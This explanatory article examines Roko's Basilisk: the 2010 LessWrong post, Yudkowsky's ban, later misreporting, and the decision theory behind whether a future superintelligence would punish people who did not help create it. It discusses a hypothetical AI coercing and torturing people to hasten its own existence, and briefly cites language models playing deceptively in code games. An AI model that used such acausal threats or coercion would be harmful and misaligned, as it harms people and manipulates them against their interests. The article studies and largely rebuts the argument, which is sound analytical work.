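# Roko's Basilisk and "immanentizing the eschaton": whether speculative superintelligence scenarios should shape the choices of people who work on AI

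## Background on superintelligence, expected value and decision theory

Roko's Basilisk is an argument that a future superintelligent AI would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The older phrase "immanentizing the eschaton" means treating the final state of the world, which in Christian theology God brings about, as something humans can produce within history. Critics now use the phrase against people who build AI. Both raise the question of how far beliefs about a superintelligence that does not yet exist should shape what people do today, such as which jobs they take, where they give money or what they say in public.

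Roko built the argument from ideas that LessWrong's readers already knew: a forecast about AI, a proposal for the goals such an AI should have, the practice of multiplying probabilities by stakes, and an unorthodox theory of rational choice. The argument looks either baffling or sillier than it was to readers who don't know these ideas.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute in 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, started LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with essays he had written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Its traffic was modest, peaking at a little over 15,000 page views a day, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. Because Yudkowsky was the founder and most prominent author, the site's community came to share his interests in AI and decision theory.

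He worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that he had founded in 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just taken over the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

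The institute was small and depended on donations. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, found that three people gave $323,000 of its income in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, and that its reserves would not cover a year of spending. The reviewer had expected a broad base of small donors. In interview notes from February 2011, Open Philanthropy (2011) reported that Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality, while a handful of colleagues tried to get the group's ideas published in academic venues.

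People were debating that summer whether to give such an institute money. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, appeared a month before Roko's. Karnofsky thought that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that people were wrong to laugh the subject off. He also thought that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Roko's post was about what might happen to potential donors who held back.

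### Superintelligence and what it would want

A superintelligence, in the sense that matters here, is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave a slightly wider definition, which covers any intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and leaves open what it runs on. He counted general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects, and which do many things much worse than one human brain. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

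In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of how superintelligence might come about. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than humans could, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought this was unquestionable, but many people have since disputed it, as Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

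Yudkowsky framed the dispute with a number from nuclear engineering. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. The first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting an improvement in its own intelligence:

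- With *k* below 1, each gain buys a smaller one and progress fizzles, because problems get harder faster than the machines get smarter.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system accounts for much of the change.
- With *k* well above 1 and a short delay between rounds, one system pulls far ahead of everything else before anyone can respond.

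Yudkowsky defended something like the last of these, though he presented the size of the returns as an open problem and used the pile only as an illustration. The difference matters for Roko's argument because Roko imagined a single AI in charge of the future. Bostrom (2005) called this kind of arrangement a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, and defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form one. He did not claim it would be good, and he pointed out that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad.

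If a superintelligence could end up in control, its makers have to decide what it should want. Simple instructions look dangerous. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of an AI that is trained to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

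He explained the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. In the sense that matters here, Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this reasoning from one missing fact to everything people would learn and reconsider, including which of their own desires they would rather not have, and from Fred to humankind.

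"Coherent" refers to that last step. The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted it to take much less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to have it push the world toward a specific outcome. If human wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer. This was not a working design, and Yudkowsky left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". But it was the best-known account on LessWrong of what a *good* superintelligence would aim for, and Roko's argument concerned that kind of AI.

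### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one donation is certain to save one life, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people and otherwise saves no one. The second has an expected value of 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 lives, so someone who maximizes expected value will choose it, even knowing that it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of achieving nothing.

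LessWrong had a slogan for this attitude, "shut up and multiply", which came up in August 2010 in the comments under Karnofsky's post. Paul Crowley argued there that a donor to the Singularity Institute did not need to be confident that the gift would reduce the risk of human extinction, because a non-negligible expected reduction was enough. Karnofsky accepted this as stated, but objected that nobody had given him a reason to believe the expected reduction was non-negligible, so he had no well-founded estimate to multiply.

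### Newcomb's problem

Even people who agree on the stakes can disagree about which probability to use when calculating expected value. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought to attention in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

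| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is the best news about results. An agent who follows it asks how likely each outcome is, given that she makes a certain choice. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it:

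0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen that instead:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that causes the best results. An agent who follows it reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. Call the probability that it is full *p*. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor will usually have predicted this and left the closed box empty, so she will leave with $1,000.

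Causal decision theorists know this but do not change their view. They usually reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can regret being in such a situation without having chosen wrongly. Yet an agent who follows causal decision theory would sign a contract binding her to take one box if she could sign it *before* the prediction, because signing would then cause the predictor to fill the box. This is called precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform.

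### Playing against a copy of oneself

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, the other player is an exact copy of oneself in a separate room, with no way to communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same sums for this version as in Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing.

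The table above therefore also fits this game, with "the copy cooperates" in place of "the closed box is full". The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room. Her copy reasons identically, so each of them collects $1,000. According to the Alignment Forum's article on Roko's Basilisk, the problem is that CDT treats the two choices as independent, even though both players know that they will either both cooperate or both defect.

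An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her copy will cooperate too. But an agent who treats every correlation as a reason to act can choose badly. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing for her health. A CDT agent smokes, which seems plainly right.

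Logical decision theories are meant to support both cooperating with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. An agent who follows one chooses as if her decision also set the output of every copy or accurate prediction of her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. A copy, or a predictor with a good model of the agent, is like the second calculator. The lesion does not model her reasoning, so her choice does not determine whether she has it.

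Three members of this family come up in discussions of the basilisk:

- Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's, and it was the version under discussion on LessWrong in 2010. Two agents who follow it can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without any contract or enforcement. The condition is demanding, though: both must be following the theory, and both must know that they are.
- Updateless decision theory came from the cryptographer Wei Dai in 2009. Its agent picks the overall policy that would have looked best before she learned anything about her situation, and then sticks to it. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks her for $100, and on heads he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The updateless agent pays even after seeing tails, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss.
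- Functional decision theory is the later formulation by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its agent asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" They argue that it earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and more than EDT in the smoking case, and that it holds up against blackmail.

In all of these theories, a choice can matter to events it does not cause, even distant or earlier ones, as long as something at that place and time contains an accurate model of the chooser. Roko's argument depends on this feature to explain how a future AI could threaten a person living now.

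Philosophers have not settled on an answer to Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, quotes Nozick's report that his friends and students divided almost evenly and that each half thought the other was being silly. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 39% of the 1,071 who gave an answer accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31% toward one. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists were less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of the 48 in the same survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one.

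Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the majority that the predictor responds only to what people will choose, not to how they reach that choice, so anyone who is predictably willing to leave the $1,000 can have the million. Two-boxers answer that by the time of the choice the million is either there or it isn't. The basilisk argument needs a future AI that reasons in one of these ways, and an AI could do so even if most decision theorists disapproved, so the vote among philosophers has limited bearing on it.

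## What Roko posted in 2010 and how LessWrong responded

Roko Mijic, who posted on LessWrong under his first name, was a prolific and respected user of the site and an intern at the Singularity Institute. On 22 July 2010 he complained on LessWrong about what he called the altruist's burden. He thought that giving a great deal to an important cause harms people's private lives. He knew of someone doing vital work on existential risks (risks that could end humanity or ruin its future) whose partner wanted them to do less of it for the sake of the relationship. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is sharply critical of LessWrong, some partners of Singularity Institute donors had threatened to leave over how much of the couple's money was going to the cause.

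The next day he posted a remedy titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". One part of that post was the argument now called Roko's Basilisk.

### The post of 23 July

The trick in the title relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. On this view, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko proposed that altruists buy a ticket after firmly committing to give all the winnings to AI research. Some version of each buyer would then donate a fortune, while the versions that lost would be out only the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

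Roko presented the punishment as a reason why a donor might need such a trick. He raised the "ominous possibility" that if a good superintelligence came to run the world, it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. He had in mind an AI that followed Yudkowsky's CEV. It would want to exist as early as possible, since each day of delay would mean about 150,000 deaths that it might have prevented. If donors in 2010 expected it to punish them for giving too little, they would give more, and a good outcome would become more likely. Roko admitted that this would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

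Under this threat, the future could be a world of "fun and plenty" for people who ignored existential risk but a living hell for many of those who had tried to reduce it, "say, the least generous half". Somebody who gave 40% of their income would therefore end up worse off than somebody who had never heard of the problem. Roko thought that giving more to avoid punishment could backfire, because an AI would be even more likely to punish a person who was already thinking in those terms.

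A threat can only motivate people who take it seriously, and Roko offered evidence that someone did. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Both the nightmares and the idea predated his post. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong user, had written in March 2010 about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of Yudkowsky's decision theory, and people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July.

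### What Roko concluded

Roko concluded that nobody should build this AI, not that people should help to build it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute's gates rather than bring in donations, he replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risk.

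Most people have met a different argument under the same name:

| | Roko's post and comments | The popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI punishes | A benevolent one that follows CEV | Any all-powerful future AI |
| Whom it punishes | People who knew about existential risks and gave less than everything | Anyone who has heard of the AI and does not help create it |
| What to do about it | Don't build an AI with this goal (and, in the meantime, buy a lottery ticket) | Help build it, or give money to those who will |

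Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who tried to correct the record in October 2015, traced the popular version to a logical error. Roko had claimed that if people built a CEV-following AI, it would punish donors who held back, and he used this claim to argue against building it. The popular version assumes the AI will be built and concludes that everyone should donate. Bensinger thought the difference mattered because the popular version sounds like an attempt to extort donations. He pointed out that the sites describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cited anyone who had used it to raise funds.

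He was right about what Roko wanted, but the post was easy to misread. Its practical advice was for donors who hoped to escape punishment, and Roko made the remark about pitchforks in the comments. A reader who saw only the passage on punishing donors could reasonably take the post for a warning to give more.

### Yudkowsky's comment and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments: "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He thought the obvious solution was to accept beneficial trades with distant agents and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out threats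 against people foolish enough to imagine them closely. He doubted that any such person knew enough for this to happen, and wasn't sure that he did himself.

Yudkowsky's comment contained a warning, a reason to think the danger was remote, and a recommended defence. Later readers often saw only the warning. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for example, replaces the advice to ignore blackmail with an ellipsis, so the quotation skips from the word "idiot" to "a genuinely dangerous thought".

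Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. In a notice left in their place, he blamed the post for "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this harm would justify the deletion even if everything discussed was false, "which is hopefully the case", and he banned the topic. Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left the site.

The ban lasted more than five years. Users alluded to the subject in code, and moderators periodically removed what they found, leaving pages full of deleted comments. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers each time a post was deleted, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his advice about blackmail. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its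 own article on the basilisk, though moderators could still remove discussions of especially low quality.

### The name

For some months people called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The name "Roko's Basilisk" comes from "BLIT", a short story by the British writer David Langford, published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In the story, researchers have discovered images that kill anyone who sees them, because the human brain cannot safely process them. A terrorist called Robbo sprays one of them, the Parrot, on walls while wearing goggles that distort his vision. After the police arrest him, he sits in his cell and cannot stop piecing the picture together from the distorted fragments he remembers, and it kills him too. The word "basilisk", after the legendary reptile with a deadly glance, appears in the story only in the secrecy marking on an official document.

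A user called jimrandomh made the comparison with Langford's images in the comments on the original post, and another, cousin_it, first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The comparison fitted because Roko's idea supposedly endangered people who merely learned of it. Robbo's death also resembles the danger Yudkowsky described, of imagining a thing in too much detail. In this usage the basilisk was the idea, but many retellings have since applied the name to the machine. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, for instance, quotes the passage about donors accurately and then refers to "the future AI (the basilisk)".

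### How the ban shaped the story

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's page on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, having inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments, according to the Alignment Forum's article. The paragraph grew into its own page, whose editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and mistook his criticism of Yudkowsky's programme for an advertisement.

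LessWrong's users would ordinarily have corrected this within days, but the ban kept them from discussing the argument on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Scholars relied on it too. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, cited RationalWiki's copy of the post because LessWrong had deleted the original. RationalWiki's own page later mixed the two versions. Near the top, its editors compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God just in case, and present the basilisk as a reason to fund certain projects. Much further down, they report that Roko wanted to point out a flaw in CEV.

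The story reached a much larger audience in July 2014, when David Auerbach wrote about it in *Slate* as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He understood the decision theory better than most journalists who followed him. He explained that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted all of its premises, and that Yudkowsky feared the idea more than he believed in the AI. But he also claimed that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", and the article ran with headline material about why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Roko had mentioned Elon Musk in the original post. In 2018 the basilisk appeared in celebrity news when Musk wrote to the musician Grimes about "Rococo Basilisk", a character in one of her videos, and the two began dating.

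### Yudkowsky's account in 2014

In August 2014, a few weeks after the *Slate* article, Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found a thought that would lead future AIs to torture whoever had it, had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he had never believed that a CEV-following AI would do such a thing, but he had worried that somebody might find a variant of the idea that worked. He saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger, because he thought reading about such ideas could not benefit anyone. He compared himself to the people in Langford's fiction who try to scrub the deadly images off the walls. He wrote that his mistake was not making clear that yelling at Roko did not mean agreeing with him.

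Yudkowsky wrote this four years later, after a good deal of ridicule, so it needs checking against what he wrote at the time. The 2010 comment supports him on the main point. In it he said a Friendly AI (his term for a superintelligence that reliably serves human values) would act to cancel out the effects of blackmail, and the blackmailers he warned about were unnamed "distant superintelligences". He does not seem to have expected the Friendly AI to do the torturing. The deletion notice fits his account less well. He wrote that the scenario was "hopefully" untrue, which would be an odd thing to say if he found it obviously wrong, unless he was thinking of the variants, as he later said. A reader in 2010 had no way to know that, and his use of capital letters made a misunderstanding more likely.

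### How many users believed it

Bensinger's main correction was that LessWrong's users had not accepted the argument. Anyone with a few points on the site could post there, and other commenters promptly rejected Roko's reasoning. Their main objection, discussed in the next section, was that an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Bensinger complained that Auerbach had glossed over how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk.

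The best support for Bensinger comes from his opponents, RationalWiki's editors, who report that the deleted comments contained "extensive refutation" of the idea. They add that the ban hurt the people it was meant to protect by hiding those refutations from anyone who was worried. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. In a 2016 opt-in survey of the site's current and former readers, about four in five respondents said they had never felt anxious about the basilisk.

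Some people were frightened, though. Besides the person with nightmares, some commenters complained that just reading the post had made them more likely targets, and distressed readers later wrote to RationalWiki for help. The section on distress and high-pressure groups returns to these readers. Other users felt they ought to take the basilisk more seriously. In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about a webcomic that had joked about it, one user said he did not care about the basilisk because he did not take elaborate reasoning from timeless decision theory too seriously, but "many here would say I should".

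Auerbach and Bensinger can both be right about part of this, since a handful of people can lose sleep over an argument that most of their community thinks is bad. Some of the sufferers thought it was bad themselves. The evidence does not support the claim that fear of the idea was widespread in the community. Nor does it support a much-repeated sentence from *Slate*, which has Yudkowsky saying that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". The closest matches in what Yudkowsky wrote that July are the deletion notice, which mentions psychological damage but not breakdowns, and an angry comment that opens by quoting Roko's own sentence about one colleague's nightmares. That quotation may be how the nightmares came to be attributed to Yudkowsky.

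For many outsiders, the ban remained the strongest evidence that LessWrong took the basilisk seriously. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the basilisk as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong and admits that it is unclear how seriously the site took it, but says Yudkowsky certainly banned the subject. The *Slate* sentence also still circulates. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) includes it in a long quotation from the commentator Carl Brown, who uses the basilisk to discredit Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence in general. Brown concedes that some of the people he is criticising reject every version of the argument, but the blog's own author still calls them "True Believers".

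### What Roko has said since

Roko came back to LessWrong briefly in December 2010 to say that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" and had never found the link that first led him to them. He was still frightened, and put the probability of the harm he had in mind at roughly 1 in 500. By 2020 he was comparing his argument to Pascal's wager and said that both fail because there are many possible gods, or AIs, and they might punish opposite things.

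In March 2025 Roko spent two hours debating Liron Shapira, a podcaster who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, and about twelve minutes of the debate were on the basilisk. According to Shapira's summary in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, Roko now thinks that giving an AI the right goals is easy, and that the greater danger is the chaos and fighting that building superintelligence would set off. He thinks humanity's prospects without AI are worse still.

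## How the threat is supposed to work and whether an AI would carry it out

Roko did not list the assumptions he was making. His argument about punishment needs six of them:

1. An AI powerful enough to control the future will one day exist.
2. That AI will want to have existed sooner.
3. It will be able to work out who foresaw it and did not help, and to punish those people or simulated copies of them.
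4. People today can predict its policy on punishment well enough for that policy to affect what they do.
5. The AI gains by punishing people who did not help.
6. A person has reason to care about what happens to a simulated copy of herself.

If all six are true, the AI will punish people who held back, and anyone who foresees this has a selfish reason to help it.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* breaks the same argument into twelve conditions and points out that each extra condition makes a story more gripping but less likely. If six premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all six would be true about one time in 64. These premises aren't independent (an AI that could simulate the dead could probably also control the future), so that figure is only an illustration. The main problems are with premises 4 and 5, which would be doubtful even if a superintelligence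 were certain to arrive.

It is easier to accept that the AI would wish it had existed sooner. Roko's benevolent AI would wish this because people die while the world waits for it. An AI with some other goal might too, since an earlier start gives more time for almost any project. But one person may not be able to change the date much. The novelist Charles Stross, cited on RationalWiki, pointed out that if the AI grows out of a simpler program that keeps improving itself, people alive today have only a remote part in producing it. He compared punishing one of them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for Hitler.

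### Alice and Bob

The decision theory is easier to follow with two agents simpler than a human and a superintelligence. Alice and Bob are computer programs that know each other's source code exactly. Alice lives now, Bob will live later, and they never meet. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not.

Alice can read this before Bob exists. If she is certain he will exist, she knows what he will do if she leaves him nothing, so she pays. Bob never sends her a message, and nothing he does later can causally affect her choice. This is an acausal threat, one that works only because the target predicts what the threatener will do.

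Whether Bob can make such a threat depends on how he makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory (CDT), he treats Alice's choice as already made, so he won't use resources to reward or punish it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he reasons that Alice had an accurate model of him when she chose. Whatever he decides about punishment, her model of him gave the same result, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If he is the kind of agent who would punish her for not paying, she predicted this and paid, so Bob doesn't have to punish anyone if the threat works as planned.

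Programs can deal with each other on something like these terms. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs instead of moves, with each program open to inspection. Such games have stable outcomes that players cannot reach when they cannot see each other's code. Some of the models' strategies were cooperative, but others were deceptive even though the code was readable.

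Unlike a reader of Roko's post, Alice has the code and is certain that Bob will exist whatever she does. In Roko's case, the AI exists only if people help build it, so those who dislike the threat can decline to help. If everyone declined, there would be no AI to punish them. The threat has force only for someone who expects other people to build the AI anyway.

### Why punishment looks pointless once the AI exists

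By the time a superintelligence could punish anyone, its targets would already have helped or failed to help create it. LessWrong commenters raised this objection in 2010, and it is still the most obvious one. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses actions by what they would cause. Punishing these people would cause suffering and use some computing power without making the AI arrive any earlier, so the AI would not do it.

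EDT gives the same answer here, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) discusses a version of the problem with transparent boxes. An agent who can already see the million gets no further evidence that it is there by leaving the $1,000 behind, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything. The predictor knows this, so such agents never find the million. An AI looking back on history is in a similar position. It can see who helped, so punishing someone who didn't help gives it no evidence that he did.

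The AI would therefore need something like updateless decision theory, whose agent sticks to its policy even when doing so has become pure cost.

Roko addressed the problem by supposing that the AI "may have precommitted" to punishment. But precommitment normally works because it comes before the event it is meant to influence, as when an agent facing Newcomb's problem signs a contract before the prediction is made. The AI would come into existence after the choices it is meant to influence, so it could not bind itself beforehand.

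The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a milder form of this difficulty in 1983, in a puzzle that grew out of his work on deterrence. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives before she is due to drink, so by then she has no reason to do it, and she knows this at midnight. The puzzle is whether she can sincerely intend to drink the toxin. She is still better placed than the AI, because her intention comes before the reward.

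A CDT agent that expected to face Newcomb-like problems would want to rewrite itself to do well in them, but only in those where the prediction came after the rewriting, because the rewriting could not affect earlier predictions. It would therefore not want to become an agent that punishes people for what they did before it existed.

Training could also matter. Casper argued that many standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, teach the system to judge each situation by the rewards still to come. A system trained this way will ignore past bargains. To make it honour them, its developers would have to score each action by the total reward of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. Casper's argument was theoretical, and he allowed that an AI might not follow one decision theory everywhere. Still, it suggests that intelligence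 alone would not make an AI inclined to punish old refusals.

### When a policy of punishing pays

Suppose that the AI does choose whole policies. Let *B* be its gain if a particular person helps, and *K* its loss from punishing that person. Let *p* be the chance that the person helps if the AI really would punish a refusal, and *D* how much lower that chance is if the AI would not really punish anyone.

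A policy of punishing refusal is then worth

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *K*

and a policy of never punishing is worth

(*p* − *D*) × *B*

The difference between them is

*D* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *K*

So punishing pays only if *D* times *B* is greater than *K* times the chance of refusal. Take *B* = 100, *K* = 1 and a 10% chance of help, which leaves a 90% chance of refusal:

| *D* | What the AI gains by punishing |
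|---|---|
| −0.02 | −2.9 |
| 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +4.1 |

The 10% chance of help does not by itself justify punishment. When *D* is zero, the AI would have received the same help without punishing anybody, so it loses 0.9 on average and gains nothing. CDT in effect always sets *D* to zero, because a later policy cannot cause an earlier choice. Logical decision theories do not fix *D* in advance, and its size depends on what the target knows.

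The break-even point in the table is less than one percentage point, and it falls further if punishment takes fewer resources. For a superintelligence in charge of the future, tormenting one person might use a negligible share of what it has. If *K* were 0.001 instead of 1, punishing would be worthwhile once *D* exceeded about 1 in 110,000. The common objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore weaker than it sounds, unless *D* is about zero.

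*D* could also be negative. If people could tell that a future AI would torture them, some who would otherwise have helped build it would refuse. The commenter who told Roko that threats would bring a mob to the institute's gates made roughly this point. If *D* is negative, punishing people would leave the AI worse off even if it took no resources.

### Telling a punisher from a bluffer

To see what *D* measures, compare a future in which the AI punishes people who held back with one in which it doesn't, where people today are equally afraid of it in both cases. If people today act the same way in both, *D* is zero.

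Alice would act differently because she would read different code. People today have Roko's post, some articles and their own speculation. No one has seen the AI's code, so all of this would be the same whichever AI is eventually built. Fear of the basilisk may well lead someone to donate, but that fear does not depend on whether the AI turns out to be a punisher, so the AI can benefit from the donation without carrying out the punishment.

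In 2014, Yudkowsky argued on Reddit that a blackmailing AI would do best if people believed its threat and it used no resources to carry it out. He compared this to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates in the expectation of cooperation. For the AI, defecting means torturing nobody. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out such tricks, but Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also said he was keeping other obstacles to himself in case someone found a way around this one, but readers can't give much weight to reasons they haven't seen. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a later LessWrong post, recommends his account as still a fairly good explanation of why such threats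 don't work on humans.

RationalWiki compares a human modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. That may be too strong, because people can predict some things about agents much cleverer than themselves. A beginner at chess can predict that a good program will beat her, but not which moves it will make. Predicting whether a superintelligence would use resources to carry out a threat after the chance to influence anyone has gone seems more like predicting a particular move than predicting who will win.

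An example by the LessWrong user Mitchell Porter, reproduced on RationalWiki, shows how much has to match for a threat of this kind to connect two strangers. An AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet. The threat works only because Egbert has chosen to simulate a possible human who happens to think of an AI like Egbert, while Tom has daydreamed about an AI that happens to be obsessed with him and takes the daydream seriously enough to buy the books. Roko's AI is less far-fetched than Egbert, since it would come from the same planet as its targets and could look through their records. It might know them very well, but they would know it only by imagining it, as Tom imagines Egbert.

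Agents who think alike can sometimes cooperate without seeing each other's source code. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An organiser picks 20 people who reason similarly about strange problems. Without talking to the others, each player either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. A player who treats her own choice as evidence about the others should give if doing so raises every other player's chance of giving by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

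That is a lot of similarity to expect, even from people selected for it. Oesterheld notes that people usually have other evidence about how others behave, so the evidence from their own choices matters less. He thinks this kind of reasoning has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth. A human and a superintelligence would resemble each other much less than two of Hofstadter's players do.

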